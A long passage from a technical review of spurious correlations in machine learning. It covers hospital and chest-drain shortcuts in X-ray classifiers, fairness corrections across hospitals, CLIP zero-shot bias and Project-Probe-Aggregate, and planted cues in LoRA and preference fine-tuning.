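The model trained on both collections has an AUROC of 0.931 on the mixed test set, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on its two parts. AUROC is the share of pairs of one patient with pneumonia and one without that are ranked correctly, and the mixed score is higher because it includes pairs from different hospitals. In the mixed test set, about 92% of the patients with pneumonia are from Mount Sinai and about 80% of those without it are from NIH. A rule that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient is therefore right for 0.92 × 0.80 = 74% of pairs. Another 25% of pairs come from the same hospital and count half because the rule ties them, which gives an AUROC of 0.86.

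To use this rule, a network has to recognize the hospital. Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital, and it was right on more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Metal markers that technicians place beside the patient were a strong clue. But on average, 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with 95% certainty, so cropping out the markers probably wouldn't stop a network from recognizing it.

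To test the explanation directly, they drew five sets of 20,000 patients. In each set, half the patients came from each hospital and 5% overall had pneumonia. Only the division of pneumonia cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUROC, mixed test set | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
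| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the model did on the hospitals it had trained on, but it did no better in Indiana. It is less certain that the imbalance made the model worse there, because Indiana has only 39 pneumonia cases and the confidence intervals overlap.

Equalizing the prevalence is a form of balancing, and it closed the gap between the familiar hospitals and the new one. However, the balanced model scored only 0.732 in Indiana, compared with 0.815 for the model trained on all the natural data. The balanced set contained only 1,000 pneumonia cases, against almost 16,000 in the two full collections, so the benefit of the additional data may have outweighed the harm from the shortcut. *When More is Less* (2023) warns that adding a dataset can instead lower performance by introducing a spurious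 correlation.

The problem can also arise when a model is trained and tested at a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department stored its images with inverted colors. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked at the images.

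### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

In a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain. Many X-rays of collapsed lungs therefore show a drain, but patients who haven't been diagnosed yet don't have one.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) found this problem when a radiologist reviewed the errors of an existing DenseNet-121 on the NIH X-rays. Many of the missed cases had no drain. The radiologist then labeled the drains in the test set, where 80% of the pneumothorax cases had one. The AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The model was therefore worse on untreated patients, for whom a missed diagnosis can be fatal.

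This gap alone doesn't prove that the network used the drain, because images with drains also had more reliable labels, as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) adds better evidence from two X-ray datasets. Its models gave higher pneumothorax scores to images with drains even when the patient had no pneumothorax. More reliable labels for the ill patients would not explain this.

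Later studies found effects of different sizes. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025), all but one of the models did better on images with drains. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller gap on NIH data, where AUROC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without.

The drain labels may partly explain the small gap. People labeled the drains in images with a pneumothorax, but a network labeled them in the other images. According to these labels, 46% of the test images without a pneumothorax contain a drain, compared with 63% of those with one, which is a weak correlation. Pedersen and colleagues looked closely at five images and found a drain in three that the network had labeled "no drain". Errors like these mix images with and without drains, which can hide a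 real difference between the two groups.

### Correcting for chest drains

*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (Kina and Petersen, 2026) tested DFR and other corrections on X-rays in which chest drains were correlated with pneumothorax. The drains were real, but Kina and Petersen selected the images so that 75% of the pneumothorax cases in the training data had a drain and 75% of the other cases did not. The main experiment used only the CheXpert X-rays on which a drain detector was most certain, so the drains may have been easier to see than usual.

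They measured the AUROC on two kinds of test image: aligned images, in which only the ill patients have a drain, and misaligned images, in which only the healthy patients do.

| | Aligned | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.995 | 0.226 |
| DFR | 0.806 | 0.452 |
| ERM, recalibrated by group | 0.73 | 0.73 |

An AUROC of 0.226 means that the ERM model scored the healthy patient with a drain above the ill patient without one in 77% of pairs. DFR did better, but still worse than guessing.

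Recalibration worked better, and it leaves the network unchanged. Its starting point is that a pneumothorax is more common among training images with a drain, so the model learns a higher starting probability for them. If π is the share of ill patients in a group and r is the model's score, the score for a group in which half the patients are ill would be

r′ = (r/π) / (r/π + (1 − r)/(1 − π))

Suppose ill and healthy patients are equally common overall. Then 75% of the patients with drains are ill, and a model that uses only the drain gives them a score of 0.75 and gives patients without drains 0.25. The formula turns both scores into 0.5, so the drain no longer affects the prediction. Kina and Petersen have the same aim, but they estimate the correction from validation data instead of applying the formula directly.

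Recalibration requires the developer to know whether each new patient has a drain, which DFR doesn't require once the model is in use. It also can't improve the ranking of patients within either group. The test set has only 25 images per group, so each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.07, but this is much smaller than the 0.28 gap between DFR and recalibration on the misaligned images.

Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, corrected for drains on the NIH images and tested the resulting model at other hospitals. A clinician warned an AI coding agent about the drains, and the agent built the model. Because the NIH dataset doesn't label drains, the agent first trained a drain detector on a small public dataset. It then balanced the training data by pneumothorax label and predicted drain status, and added adversarial training, which trains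 a second classifier to predict the drain from the network's features and trains the network to make that classifier fail.

The partial correlation between the model's predictions and the presence of a drain fell from 0.53 to 0.07. The share of false alarms that occurred on images with drains fell from 40% to 19%, close to the 16% expected if drains had no effect. On images without drains, the AUROC rose in all five test collections. For example, it rose from 0.873 to 0.963 on the Vietnamese VinDr-CXR data and from 0.701 to 0.898 at a hospital in Nagoya. It rose less on SIIM-ACR (from 0.817 to 0.861), which is also a weaker test because its images come from the same place as the training data.

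This is the clearest case here where a correction helped on natural data and kept helping elsewhere. It's unclear which part helped, because the agent also used two general regularization techniques and up to 30 rounds of tuning. The final model detects only 55% of the pneumothoraces in patients who already have a drain, and the agent's own instructions advise against using it for these patients.

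### Last-layer retraining on skin images

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested DFR on photographs of skin lesions from the ISIC archive. Nearly half of the 17,881 benign images show a colored patch stuck to the patient's skin, but none of the 2,513 malignant images do. DFR needs examples of every group, so Le et al. pasted patches onto 60 malignant validation images and 479 malignant test images. They then refit the last layer on 60 images per group.

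| Accuracy | ERM | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report that DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 64.4% to 85.8%, but they define the worst group as the one with the lowest accuracy under ERM. After the refit, benign lesions without a patch had the lowest accuracy, at 77.7%, so worst-group accuracy in the usual sense rose by 13 points instead of 21. Average accuracy fell from 90.1% to 87.4%.

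DFR may have corrected for class imbalance rather than for the patches. If the ERM model had treated a patch as strong evidence of a benign lesion, pasting one onto a malignant image should have lowered its accuracy, but accuracy on malignant lesions was about the same with and without a patch. A simpler explanation is that ERM tends to predict "benign" because only 12% of the training images are malignant. DFR's balanced refit would then raise accuracy on malignant lesions and lower it on benign ones even if no image had a patch.

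The refit may also have introduced a new shortcut. After DFR, malignant lesions with a pasted patch are easier to classify than those without one. Only the malignant images had patches pasted in, while the patches in benign images are real, so the new last layer could be using traces of the pasting. A developer who creates a missing group by editing images should edit some images of the other class in the same way.

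Le and colleagues also looked at which parts of the images activated the network's features. Some features responded only to the lesion and some only to the patch, and DFR could keep or drop these. Others responded to the patch when there was one and to the lesion otherwise. DFR kept some of these mixed features, because a new last layer can change a feature's weight but not what it responds to. Le and colleagues acknowledge that the activation maps are only approximate, so this evidence is suggestive.

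### Fairness corrections at other hospitals

A correction can work at the hospital that supplied the training data and fail at another. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 3,456 models trained on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of X-rays from Boston. The models covered four diagnoses, four demographic attributes (age, race, sex, and race combined with sex) and six training methods, including ERM, resampling, Group DRO and two kinds of adversarial training. The paper measures the fairness gap, which for a disease is the difference between two groups in the share of ill patients the model misses.

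With ERM, the gap between age groups was as large as 30 points. Models whose features revealed more about a patient's age, race or sex tended to have larger gaps. On new patients from Boston, Group DRO and adversarial training could close the gap with little loss of AUROC. But models with smaller gaps were often less well calibrated across groups, so the same score could mean different risks for patients in different groups.

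Yang and colleagues then tested the models on five other X-ray collections. Models with a higher AUROC in Boston also had a higher AUROC elsewhere, but models that were fairer in Boston weren't always fairer elsewhere. When the diagnosis was fluid around the lungs and the attribute was age, the correlation between the fairness gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere was 0.98. For pneumothorax and race combined with sex, it was −0.50. The correlation was negative for five of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute, and weak for three more.

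In one example, a model that identifies healthy X-rays had almost the same error rate for men and women on CheXpert, the dataset it was trained on. On the Boston data, its rate of wrongly calling ill patients healthy rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, creating a gap of 3.2 points. A correction on CheXpert would have had almost no gap to remove.

Choosing the model whose features revealed least about the attribute led to smaller gaps outside Boston than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. Adversarial training had the smallest average gap across 42 external comparisons. The reported p-values, some below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, make these results look more certain than they are. The p-values seem to come from comparing 1,000 resamples of the same 42 results as if each were new data.

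Adversarial training became less fair as the shift in age grew in *Robust Mitigation of Age-Dependent Confounding Effects via Sample-Difficulty Decorrelation* (2026). Its fairness gap between age groups on MIMIC rose from 21.7% to 32.2%, close to that of ERM. On the chest X-rays in the same study, JTT's AUROC was about 3 points lower than ERM's. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) finds that a well-tuned ERM model can match or beat specialized fairness methods, and that no method is best on every dataset. RandAug, which applies random changes to the training images, improved fairness and accuracy on several datasets.

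These results are only partly about spurious correlations, because age and sex can affect a patient's risk, whereas a colored patch has no effect on cancer. Yang and colleagues therefore warn against always removing all demographic information.

### Text, wildlife and satellite images

The benchmark collection *WILDS* contains ten datasets with shifts that occur in real use. CivilComments is one of them. Three others show how much the tasks differ:

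- **iWildCam** has 203,029 photographs from 323 automatic wildlife cameras, and the task is to identify 182 animal species. The cameras in the test set do not appear in the training set. Each camera has its own background, lighting and mix of animals, so a network can learn to associate a species with a place.
- **FMoW** has satellite images of 62 kinds of buildings and land use. The training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 or later. In the example *WILDS* gives, accuracy is 55.3% in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa.
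- **Amazon** has product reviews, and the task is to predict the star rating for reviewers who are not in the training set. The score is the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile.

ERM did substantially worse under the new conditions on every dataset, and existing methods for handling such shifts did not eliminate this drop. *WILDS* also cites earlier work in which a method that improved robustness on a standard image dataset consistently reduced it on satellite images.

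The structure of the data partly explains this. On CivilComments, where Group DRO and balancing brought large gains, the groups in the test set also appear in the training set. Images from a new wildlife camera aren't in the training data, so no weighting of the old cameras directly covers them. The methods can still help if the old cameras vary enough for the network to learn not to rely on the background.

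It is also unclear how much of each gap comes from spurious correlations. FMoW has far fewer images from Africa than from the Americas, and buildings of the same type may look different there. The same doubt applies to the regional gap on Dollar Street's household photographs. *WILDS* also overstates how often natural shifts reduce performance, because it leaves out datasets with no noticeable drop. These included restaurant and business reviews by new Yelp users and driving scenes from new locations.

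### Several spurious attributes at once

Most benchmarks have one labeled spurious attribute, but a class in a large image collection can have several. Correcting for one can increase the model's reliance on another. Li and colleagues (2023) describe this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, which introduced the UrbanCars dataset. They also found a natural example in ImageNet, where networks use watermarks as well as backgrounds and textures.

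The max-margin classifier from the section on theory shows how this can happen. Suppose the car, the street behind it and an object beside it are three features, each +1 or −1, that match the label in every training image. The smallest weights that give a margin of 1 are 1/3 for each feature. If the developer adds images in which only the street is misleading, the weight on the street falls to zero, and the weights on the car and the object rise to 1/2 each.

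| Margin on a new image | Before the correction | After |
|---|---|---|
| Only the street is misleading | 1/3 | 1 |
| Only the object is misleading | 1/3 | 0 |

The correction works as the developer intended, and the model also relies more on the car. But the model can no longer classify images with a misleading object. A developer who measures accuracy only on groups defined by the street would see an improvement.

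Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2023), in *ASPIRE*, look for such attributes automatically. One of their datasets is Hard ImageNet, which has 15 ImageNet classes with several spurious features each and no group labels. Most pictures of dog sleds, for example, also show a dog, and networks fail to recognize a sled without one. ASPIRE works as follows:

1. Train a network with ERM and select some images it classifies correctly.
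2. Write a caption for each image with a captioning model, and have a language model list the objects and the background.
3. Remove one object at a time with an image editor, or replace the background, and classify the edited image.
4. If the prediction is now wrong, record the object or background as a possible spurious feature of that class.
5. For the features that come up most often, generate new training images of the class without them, and retrain.

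ERM reached 74.3% average accuracy on Hard ImageNet but only 12.6% on the worst group. The worst-group figure probably depends on very few images, since each class has 25 test images with the spurious features and 25 without them. Across four datasets, including Waterbirds and CelebA, adding the generated images raised the worst-group accuracy of earlier methods by 1 to 38%.

The search can find several features per class, but only those a caption would mention. It would not find the hospital differences in the pneumonia data, which were spread over most of the image. Artifacts left by the editor can also cause wrong predictions, so a person should check the list before retraining.

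### Telling spurious correlation from other causes

A spurious correlation is only one possible cause of a drop in accuracy at a new hospital. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) report that their COVID-19 classifier had an AUROC of 0.76 on one set of chest X-rays and 0.67 on another from the same institution. To investigate the drop, they retrained and fine-tuned the model on the second set, added an L2 penalty, and divided the first set in 200 new ways. They used the new divisions to check whether the original result depended on a lucky split, which correcting for spurious correlations could not fix.

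**Changed prevalence** can make a model look much worse even if it recognizes the disease as well as before. When Zech and colleagues set the threshold of the Mount Sinai model to catch 95% of pneumonia cases, 48.2% of the patients it flagged at Mount Sinai had pneumonia. At NIH, only 1.4% did. The model wrongly flagged 56.8% of the healthy patients at Mount Sinai. If this rate had stayed the same and only the prevalence had fallen to 1.2%, the share of flagged patients with pneumonia would have been

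0.95 · 0.012 / (0.95 · 0.012 + 0.568 · 0.988) = 2.0%

Nearly all of the drop therefore comes from prevalence. The rest, from 2.0% to 1.4%, comes from more false alarms among healthy patients. Group balancing would not restore the 48.2%, because pneumonia is rare at NIH.

A poorly placed threshold is another possibility. In a 2025 systematic review, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, models lost up to 24% of their specificity (the share of healthy patients they classify correctly) at new sites, while sensitivity mostly stayed above 85%. Models that score all patients too high at a new site would produce this pattern. It is worth trying to adjust the threshold on a few hundred local images before retraining.

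**Label errors** can make a model appear to fail on a group. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a dataset of bone and joint X-rays labeled normal or abnormal. A model's AUROC was 0.91 overall but only 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, which made up 43% of the cases they checked. However, only 60% of the patients with this disease were labeled abnormal. These labels have to be corrected before upweighting the group, because upweighting it would also upweight its label errors.

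The definition of a label can also differ between hospitals. At Mount Sinai, a report that mentioned pneumonia as a possibility counted as positive, whereas the other two hospitals used a stricter standard. Some of the large difference in prevalence may therefore come from labeling.

**Rare or subtle cases** can be hard even when there is no shortcut. In another of Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' datasets, a network detected 98.1% of hip fractures but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. More examples or sharper images might help with these cases, but a correction designed for networks that rely on a spurious feature is less likely to.

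**Missing populations** leave a model without relevant examples. All the Indiana X-rays came from outpatients, while most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from patients too ill to travel to the radiology department. Even a model that did not use the hospital to make its predictions would have had few milder cases to learn from.

**Case mix** can create an apparent accuracy gap between groups that the model treats alike. If older patients have more of the diseases that are hard to see, the model will be less accurate for them even if age has no effect on it. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) controls for this by drawing the same number of images for each combination of diagnosis and label in every demographic group. A developer who knows the diagnoses can do the same with an existing test set, without training anything.

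### Inferred causes and unrecorded groups

In natural data, researchers usually infer the cause by comparing groups that may differ in several ways. Patients with drains, for example, may also have larger pneumothoraces or lie in a different position. An experiment that changes only one thing gives better evidence, as when Zech and colleagues varied the prevalence. Researchers can also remove an object from an image, if the editing itself doesn't affect the prediction.

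Comparing groups also requires a dataset that records them. Yang and colleagues could not check racial gaps on four of their six X-ray collections because those four don't record race. Technical details are often missing as well. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that an audit based on recorded attributes can't detect failures caused by image properties that nobody recorded.

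Clustering the network's features is the usual alternative. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues clustered the pneumothorax cases, drains appeared in 17% of a cluster with many errors and 84% of one with few, so a person looking at the clusters would probably have noticed the drains. The same method found no useful division in the bone and joint X-rays. One reason to expect such failures, given in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes*, is that training encourages networks to discard irrelevant variation. The features may then contain too little information about the unrecorded attribute to separate the groups.

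Looking at a model's errors takes little time and needs no group labels. If 30% of the errors share a visible attribute, a random sample of 20 has a 96% chance of including at least three with that attribute. If only 5% share it, the chance is 8%. The reviewer also has to recognize the pattern, which usually requires a specialist for medical images.

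## Experiments on large pretrained models

A project with little compute usually starts from a model that someone else has pretrained on a very large collection of images or text, and adapts at most a small part of it. On some tasks, this greatly improves performance on the group where the model does worst. On others, the spurious correlations come from the pretraining data, which the developer often can't inspect, rather than from the project's own data, where the developer can count the groups.

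### Zero-shot classification

Image-text models such as CLIP consist of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other does the same for a piece of text. Pretraining on images and their captions moves the embeddings of matching pairs close together. A developer can then classify images without any training examples, which is called zero-shot classification, by writing a prompt for each class and choosing the closest one:

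predicted class = the class c that maximizes cos(image embedding, embedding of "a photo of a c")

The classifier can still perform poorly on some groups, because web captions have their own correlations. If most photographs captioned with a seabird's name also show the sea, the embedding of that name ends up close to pictures of the sea as well as the bird.

*Project-Probe-Aggregate* (Zhu, Cui et al., 2025) tested CLIP ViT-L/14 in this way. Average accuracy was 88.2% on Waterbirds and 85.9% on CelebA, but worst-group accuracy was only 26.5% and 27.0%, respectively. On MetaShift's cat-versus-dog task, worst-group accuracy was 93.2%, so some tasks have no weak group to correct.

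The prompts may cause part of the failure. "Waterbird" and "landbird" contain the names of the two backgrounds, so an image of water matches the word "waterbird" whatever bird it shows. On CelebA, adding "man" or "woman" to the prompts raised worst-group accuracy from 27.0% to 66.9%. Rewriting a prompt takes almost no compute, so it is worth trying before any training. The developer still needs some examples with known groups to see whether it helped.

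*Concept Regions Matter*, a 2025 paper that tests 18 CLIP versions, adds that accuracy alone can't distinguish reliance on the background from confusion between similar classes. It therefore also examines which image regions the model uses.

### Model size and training data

Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public image-text models zero-shot. The models have 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. Besides CelebA, the tests included UrbanCars, where both the background and a nearby object are spurious attributes. The first two rows of the table give rank correlations across all the models. The last row gives the mean change in 26 comparisons between a smaller and a larger model that were otherwise alike.

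| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Correlation with training-data size | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Mean change with a larger model | +2.6 points | −0.6 points | −4.2 points |

Sarridis and colleagues conclude that a larger model lowers worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, but the evidence is weak. The 26 changes in accuracy range from −48 to +35 points, with 12 gains and 13 losses. Their mean is −4.2 points and their standard deviation is about 24, so the average drop could easily be chance. The results do show that a developer can't count on a larger model to raise worst-group accuracy. Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83% and 85% scored 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4% on UrbanCars.

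The quality of the training data seems to matter, but it is hard to say how much. Models trained on the curated dataset DFNDR-2B averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole gap to curation. However, models trained on DFN-2B, which is also curated and about as large, averaged only 62.8%. Models trained on the curated MetaCLIP-400M did worse (47.5%) than those trained on the loosely filtered LAION-400M (60.3%). These averages also mix different network designs.

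The best model overall, a version of SigLIP, reached 89.2% on CelebA and 86.4% on UrbanCars without any training on either task. Its CelebA score is about the same as the 88.9% that Sagawa and colleagues got from Group DRO with 162,770 group labels. The CelebA score is somewhat inflated because the model was the best of 194 on the test images. But trying several public models only requires running the validation images through each one once, and the choice of model can matter more than any correction method.

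Pretraining can also replace one weakness with another. *From What to How* (2025) finds that CLIP is less affected by spurious visual cues than linear classifiers are, but more affected by text in an image and by ambiguous words such as "crane". Larger CLIP versions did better in its tests.

### Project-Probe-Aggregate

When zero-shot accuracy is too low, the next step that takes the least compute is to train a linear probe on the frozen image embeddings. On skewed data, a probe trained with ERM can do worse than the zero-shot classifier. Using CLIP's ResNet-50, Zhu and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 54.2% with zero-shot classification to 7.9% with an ERM probe, and from 55.0% to 11.9% on CelebA. The Waterbirds result may overstate the risk, because the same kind of probe reached 62.9% on the slightly larger ResNet-101.

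Their own method, Project-Probe-Aggregate (PPA), also trains only linear classifiers and needs no group labels for training. Like JTT, it infers groups from the errors of a first model, but it uses the text encoder to make that model rely on the spurious attribute.

**Project.** PPA embeds the class names as text and puts them in the rows of a matrix Z. It then removes those directions from every image embedding x:

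Πx, where Π = I − Zᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹Z

Πx has lost much of the information about the class itself, so a linear classifier trained on it has to use whatever else predicts the label. In the worked example in the theory section, a least-squares regression with both features puts no weight on the spurious one, because the core feature equals the label. If projection removes the core feature, the spurious feature's weight becomes its average product with the label divided by its average square, which is 4/25 = 0.16. The classifier then predicts from the spurious feature alone and gets every minority example wrong.

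**Probe.** PPA splits each class into the examples this classifier gets right and those it gets wrong, giving four groups for two classes. It then trains a second linear classifier on the original embeddings to predict the group. During training, it adds τ · ln β to each group's score, where β is the group's share of the data and τ is a setting close to 1. If the inferred groups matched the true Waterbirds groups and τ were 1, this would lower the score for waterbirds on land by 4.1 relative to landbirds on land. The classifier has to learn a higher score for waterbirds on land to compensate, and PPA removes the adjustment after training.

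**Aggregate.** PPA adds the weight vectors of the groups in each class. The result is an ordinary linear classifier that predicts the class, so the developer doesn't need to know a new image's group.

Zhu and colleagues present a proof that this classifier minimizes the average error over the groups. The proof has a gap, so the evidence for the method comes from its experiments. The last step treats e^s as proportional to s, where s is a group's score. The optimal rule adds e^s over the groups in each class, whereas PPA adds the scores. Suppose the two waterbird groups score 5 and −5 and the two landbird groups score 1 and 1. The optimal rule compares 148 with 5.4 and chooses "waterbird", while PPA compares 0 with 2 and chooses "landbird".

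The table gives worst-group accuracy on frozen CLIP embeddings, except in the row where PPA trains all the weights. Contrastive adapters are small added networks that move the embeddings of different groups within the same class closer together. The last two methods use true group labels.

| | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | CelebA, ResNet-50 | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
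| Zero-shot | 54.2% | 55.0% | 26.5% | 27.0% |
| Linear probe, ERM | 7.9% | 11.9% | 65.9% | 28.3% |
| JTT | 61.7% | 60.2% | 83.6% | 75.6% |
| Contrastive adapters | 83.7% | 90.0% | 86.9% | 84.6% |
| PPA | 84.3% | 91.1% | 87.2% | 90.4% |
| PPA, all weights | 83.7% | 91.8% | – | – |
| DFR | 73.2% | 80.0% | 89.7% | 85.6% |
| Group DRO | 75.1% | 84.1% | 90.8% | 88.3% |

Zhu and colleagues state in the abstract that PPA tunes less than 0.01% of parameters, but their count for the ResNet-50 is 4,096 of 25,557,032, or 0.016%. Tuning the whole network instead changed accuracy by less than a point on both datasets. That experiment apparently used PPA's loss, so it doesn't show how PPA compares with ordinary ERM fine-tuning of the whole network.

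PPA clearly beats older methods in some comparisons but not in others. On Waterbirds it is less than a point ahead of contrastive adapters, which *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) introduced three years earlier. CFR, which also needs no group labels for training, scored 88.2% on Waterbirds with the ViT-L/14, a point above PPA. PPA has a clearer lead on CelebA with the ViT-L/14 and on MetaShift, where it raised the ResNet-50's score from 86.2% zero-shot to 90.8%, while contrastive adapters lowered it to 77.9%.

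In an ablation on Waterbirds, the adjusted group loss alone raised the ERM probe from 7.9% to 81.6%, and projection added less than 3 points. On CelebA, the loss alone reached 70.0%, and projection raised this to 91.1%, close to the 91.5% reached with true group labels. The text encoder seems to supply the information about the CelebA groups that AFR could not get from an ERM model's predictions.

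PPA still needs group labels for model selection. Zhu and colleagues chose τ and the stopping point using worst-group validation accuracy, although fixing τ at 1 lowered the result by at most 1.6 points. They also warn that the method may fail when the text encoder has little information about the classes, for example with X-rays of a specific illness.

### Pretrained models as annotators

Pretrained models can also help with annotation by naming likely spurious attributes or labeling them in each image. *SAGE* describes RoboShot, which uses a language model to suggest attributes that might be spurious, and TIE*, which uses prompts about the attribute to infer its value for each image. *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations* (2025) uses such inferred values as group labels for training.

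The best available figure on how reliably a model can name spurious cues comes from Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*. They collected 11,225 questions about images that GPT-4o had answered wrongly and asked GPT-4o which errors came from a spurious cue. It named a cue for 1,717 of them, but human reviewers accepted only 194 of those (11%). Newer models may do better, but at that rate a person still needs to check any list of attributes the model suggests.

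Labeling a known attribute is easier, but even a small error rate has a large effect on rare groups. Suppose a model labels the Waterbirds backgrounds with 95% accuracy. It would correctly label about 53 of the 56 waterbirds on land, but it would also label about 53 of the 1,057 waterbirds on water as being on land, so half of the inferred group would be wrong. At 99% accuracy, about a sixth of the group would be wrong.

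An inferred worst group that includes many images from other groups can still be good enough for training. On Waterbirds, PPA's first classifier misclassified 80% of the true worst group, and these images made up 44% of its errors. JTT's error set included almost as many of the worst group's images (79%), but they made up only 24% of the set. PPA reached 84.3% worst-group accuracy with its inferred groups and 86.8% with the true ones. The same grouping errors would be more serious in validation. If half the images in the supposed worst group belong to an easy group, a true accuracy of 40% can look like 70%.

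### Planted cues in fine-tuning

Language models have the same problem, and researchers usually study it by planting a cue in the fine-tuning data. In *LoRA Users Beware*, Sekhsaria, Mateos Salles and colleagues (2025) tested LoRA, a common low-compute fine-tuning technique. LoRA keeps a model's weights fixed and trains small matrices whose product is added to them. The researchers inserted a single date into training texts so that it was linked to one of two classes.

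*LoRA Users Beware* reports that the model assigned 14,003 of 25,000 texts to class 0 before the training examples were modified. When every example was modified and the date was linked to class 0, the number rose to 24,686. When the date was linked to class 1, it fell to 512. The LoRA settings that used the least compute were also the most vulnerable to heavy injection, which matters for projects that choose LoRA to save compute. A follow-up, *Paraphrasing Away Malicious Tokens*, proposes rewriting the texts to remove such cues.

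*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compares supervised fine-tuning, which trains on the correct answers, with DPO and KTO, which also learn from rejected answers. The researchers planted patterns in 10% or 90% of the training data for Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. In one test, the correct answers contained an irrelevant date and the incorrect ones didn't. Natural cues are weaker and less tidy than these planted patterns.

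No method was best on every task. On questions about a document, supervised fine-tuning often scored 40% to 48%, while DPO and KTO scored 30% to 34%, but DPO and KTO did better on math problems. Raising the share of planted data from 10% to 90% lowered accuracy in some tasks and hardly changed it or raised it in others. These results don't directly measure reliance on the cue, because Shuieh and colleagues had no condition without planted data and measured accuracy on the general task instead of on examples where the cue points to the wrong answer.

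A spurious correlation can also arise without anyone planting it. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that the way people select fine-tuning data can tie the intended skill to a persona. For instance, if all the examples sound like a teacher, the model may sound like one on every topic, even those absent from the data.

### Preference training

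DPO trains a language model on pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other. It increases the margin between them, which in a simplified linear model is

m = β · (core weights · core difference + spurious weights · spurious difference)

The differences are between the features of the preferred response and those of the rejected one, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) shows two ways the spurious weights can grow. The preferred response may have more of the spurious feature on average, for example if it is usually longer. The spurious feature may also be correlated with a core feature, for example if longer responses tend to be more accurate. Both are properties of the data distribution, so collecting more pairs from the same source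 doesn't remove them.

Their remedy is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ only in the spurious feature. Each of the two counts as the winner equally often, so a model that favors one of them pays for it. Averaged over both orders, a tie whose features differ by d changes the spurious weights in proportion to

(β/2) · tanh(m/2) · d

A tie with a margin of 0 has no effect, because the model already scores both options equally. The effect is about 10% of its maximum at a margin of 0.2 and 96% at a margin of 4.

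In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (October 2026) used this to choose ties. They rank the candidates by margin size, which requires running the model on each response but no further training. They tested the method on Llama-3.2-1B in two tasks with planted cues. In one task, the model recommends one of two hotels, and seven irrelevant fields such as building age predict the better one. In the other, the safer of two responses usually contains more copies of an emoji. The test data reversed both correlations.

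| Accuracy with 500 ties | Hotels | Emoji |
|---|---|---|
| Random ties | 74.6% | 59.3% |
| Ties with the largest margins | 92.1% | 68.4% |

On hotels, 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones. The emoji result is much less convincing, since 68.4% is still low for a choice between two responses. The method also requires a way to change the cue without changing the response's quality. Removing emoji is easy, but shortening a response without making it less useful is harder, and *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* lists length and agreeable tone among the features that reward models exploit.

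### Prompts as a cue and as a remedy

Irrelevant text can affect a language model even without fine-tuning. *Spurious Prompts* (2026) searched for prompts unrelated to the task and tested them on models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Averaged over seven benchmarks, these prompts did about as well as prompts optimized for the task, and sometimes better. A prompt that raises validation accuracy may therefore work for reasons unrelated to its meaning, and it may not help on different data.

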